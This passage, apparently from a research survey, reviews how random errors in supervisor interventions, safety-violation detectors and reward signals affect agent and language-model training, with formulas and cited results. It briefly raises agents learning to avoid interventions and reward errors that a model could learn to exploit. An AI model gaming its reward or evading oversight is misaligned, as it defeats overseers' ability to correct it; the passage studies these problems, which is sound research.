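Other studies have added random errors to violation signals, and their agents usually coped well. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) describes an agent that loses 1 point whenever a supervisor intervenes. If the supervisor misses a share $p_{\text{fn}}$ of the moments that call for intervention, the average penalty at those moments shrinks from 1 to $1-p_{\text{fn}}$. The agent tolerated such misses very well, which is consistent with the fact that a weaker penalty still works as long as it exceeds what the agent gains from the violation.

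False alarms had a different effect because each intervention ended the episode, so the agent never experienced what came next. If a false alarm occurs with probability $p_{\text{fp}}$ at each of $T$ steps, the chance of at least one in an episode is

$$1-(1-p_{\text{fp}})^T.$$

Performance suffered somewhat when the chance of at least one false alarm in an episode was extremely high, for example above 90%. In an episode of 100 steps, a false-alarm rate of only 2.3% per step gives a 90% chance.

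*TraCeS* (2025) added errors one stage earlier, to the labels used to train a violation detector. The detector learned from 1,000 recordings, each labeled for whether the agent had broken a safety limit. With up to 10% of the labels wrong, the trained agents stayed near or below the limit in every task. With 20% wrong, violations increased modestly in some tasks. Rewards fell gradually, which *TraCeS* attributes to the detector becoming more cautious as its labels became less certain.

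*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) tested only false alarms. A language model moved through simple grid worlds, received warnings of danger, and reflected on them between episodes. In two of the five worlds, performance did not change with a false-alarm rate of 50%. One of these had a button that the agent had to avoid stepping on, so warnings anywhere else were easy to dismiss. In a third world, where the agent had to avoid pushing boxes into positions it could not undo, the score fell from 43 to 35 at a false-alarm rate of 10%.

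None of these three studies added a blind spot like the one in the rain example. Their results support the arithmetic for random errors, but they don't show that a violation detector with the same average accuracy would be safe if its misses followed a pattern.

### What theory can predict

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) asks whether random errors change only the speed of learning or also its outcome. It models training as a kind of natural selection, in which types of answer that earn more reward become more common. The simplest equation of this kind, for a share $p$ of correct answers, is

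$$\frac{dp}{dt}=J\,p\,(1-p).$$

Under this equation, the time to rise from 20% to 90% correct is $3.6/J$, in arbitrary units. Halving $J$ doubles this time but doesn't change the final accuracy. If $J$ is zero, accuracy doesn't systematically improve, and if $J$ is negative, it falls to zero.

Gupta and Joshi say the paper's experiments with program-writing models broadly agree, but the experiments also show that $J$ alone doesn't determine the score. At a $J$ of 0.3, models scored 16.0 when most errors were misses and 14.6 when most were false alarms, compared with 20.8 without errors. The extra noise from false alarms when successes are rare may explain part of this difference.

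Random errors can also change the final result if training penalises a model for moving away from its original behaviour. In the tilt formula from the drawer experiments, multiplying every score by $J$ has the same effect as dividing the penalty setting $\beta$ by $J$. Suppose a model starts at 20% correct, $\beta$ is 0.5, and correct answers score 1 and wrong ones 0. Without errors, the model ends at 65% correct. With a $J$ of 0.5, it ends at 40%, however long training lasts.

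Models also respond differently to reward errors, in ways that the theory doesn't explain. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment that reversed the rewards for a fixed share of the questions. With 40% reversed, one Qwen model still reached 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% without errors. A Llama model collapsed at 30%, although $J$ was still 0.4, where the theory predicts only slower learning. Generalising from the existing evidence is therefore risky, because 44 of the 46 training studies in their survey used a Qwen model.

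The biggest gap concerns errors that a model can learn to exploit, for which Gupta and Joshi found no theory comparable to the one for random errors. The conditional advantage helps explain why some triggers cause a collapse and others don't, but only after someone has identified the trigger.
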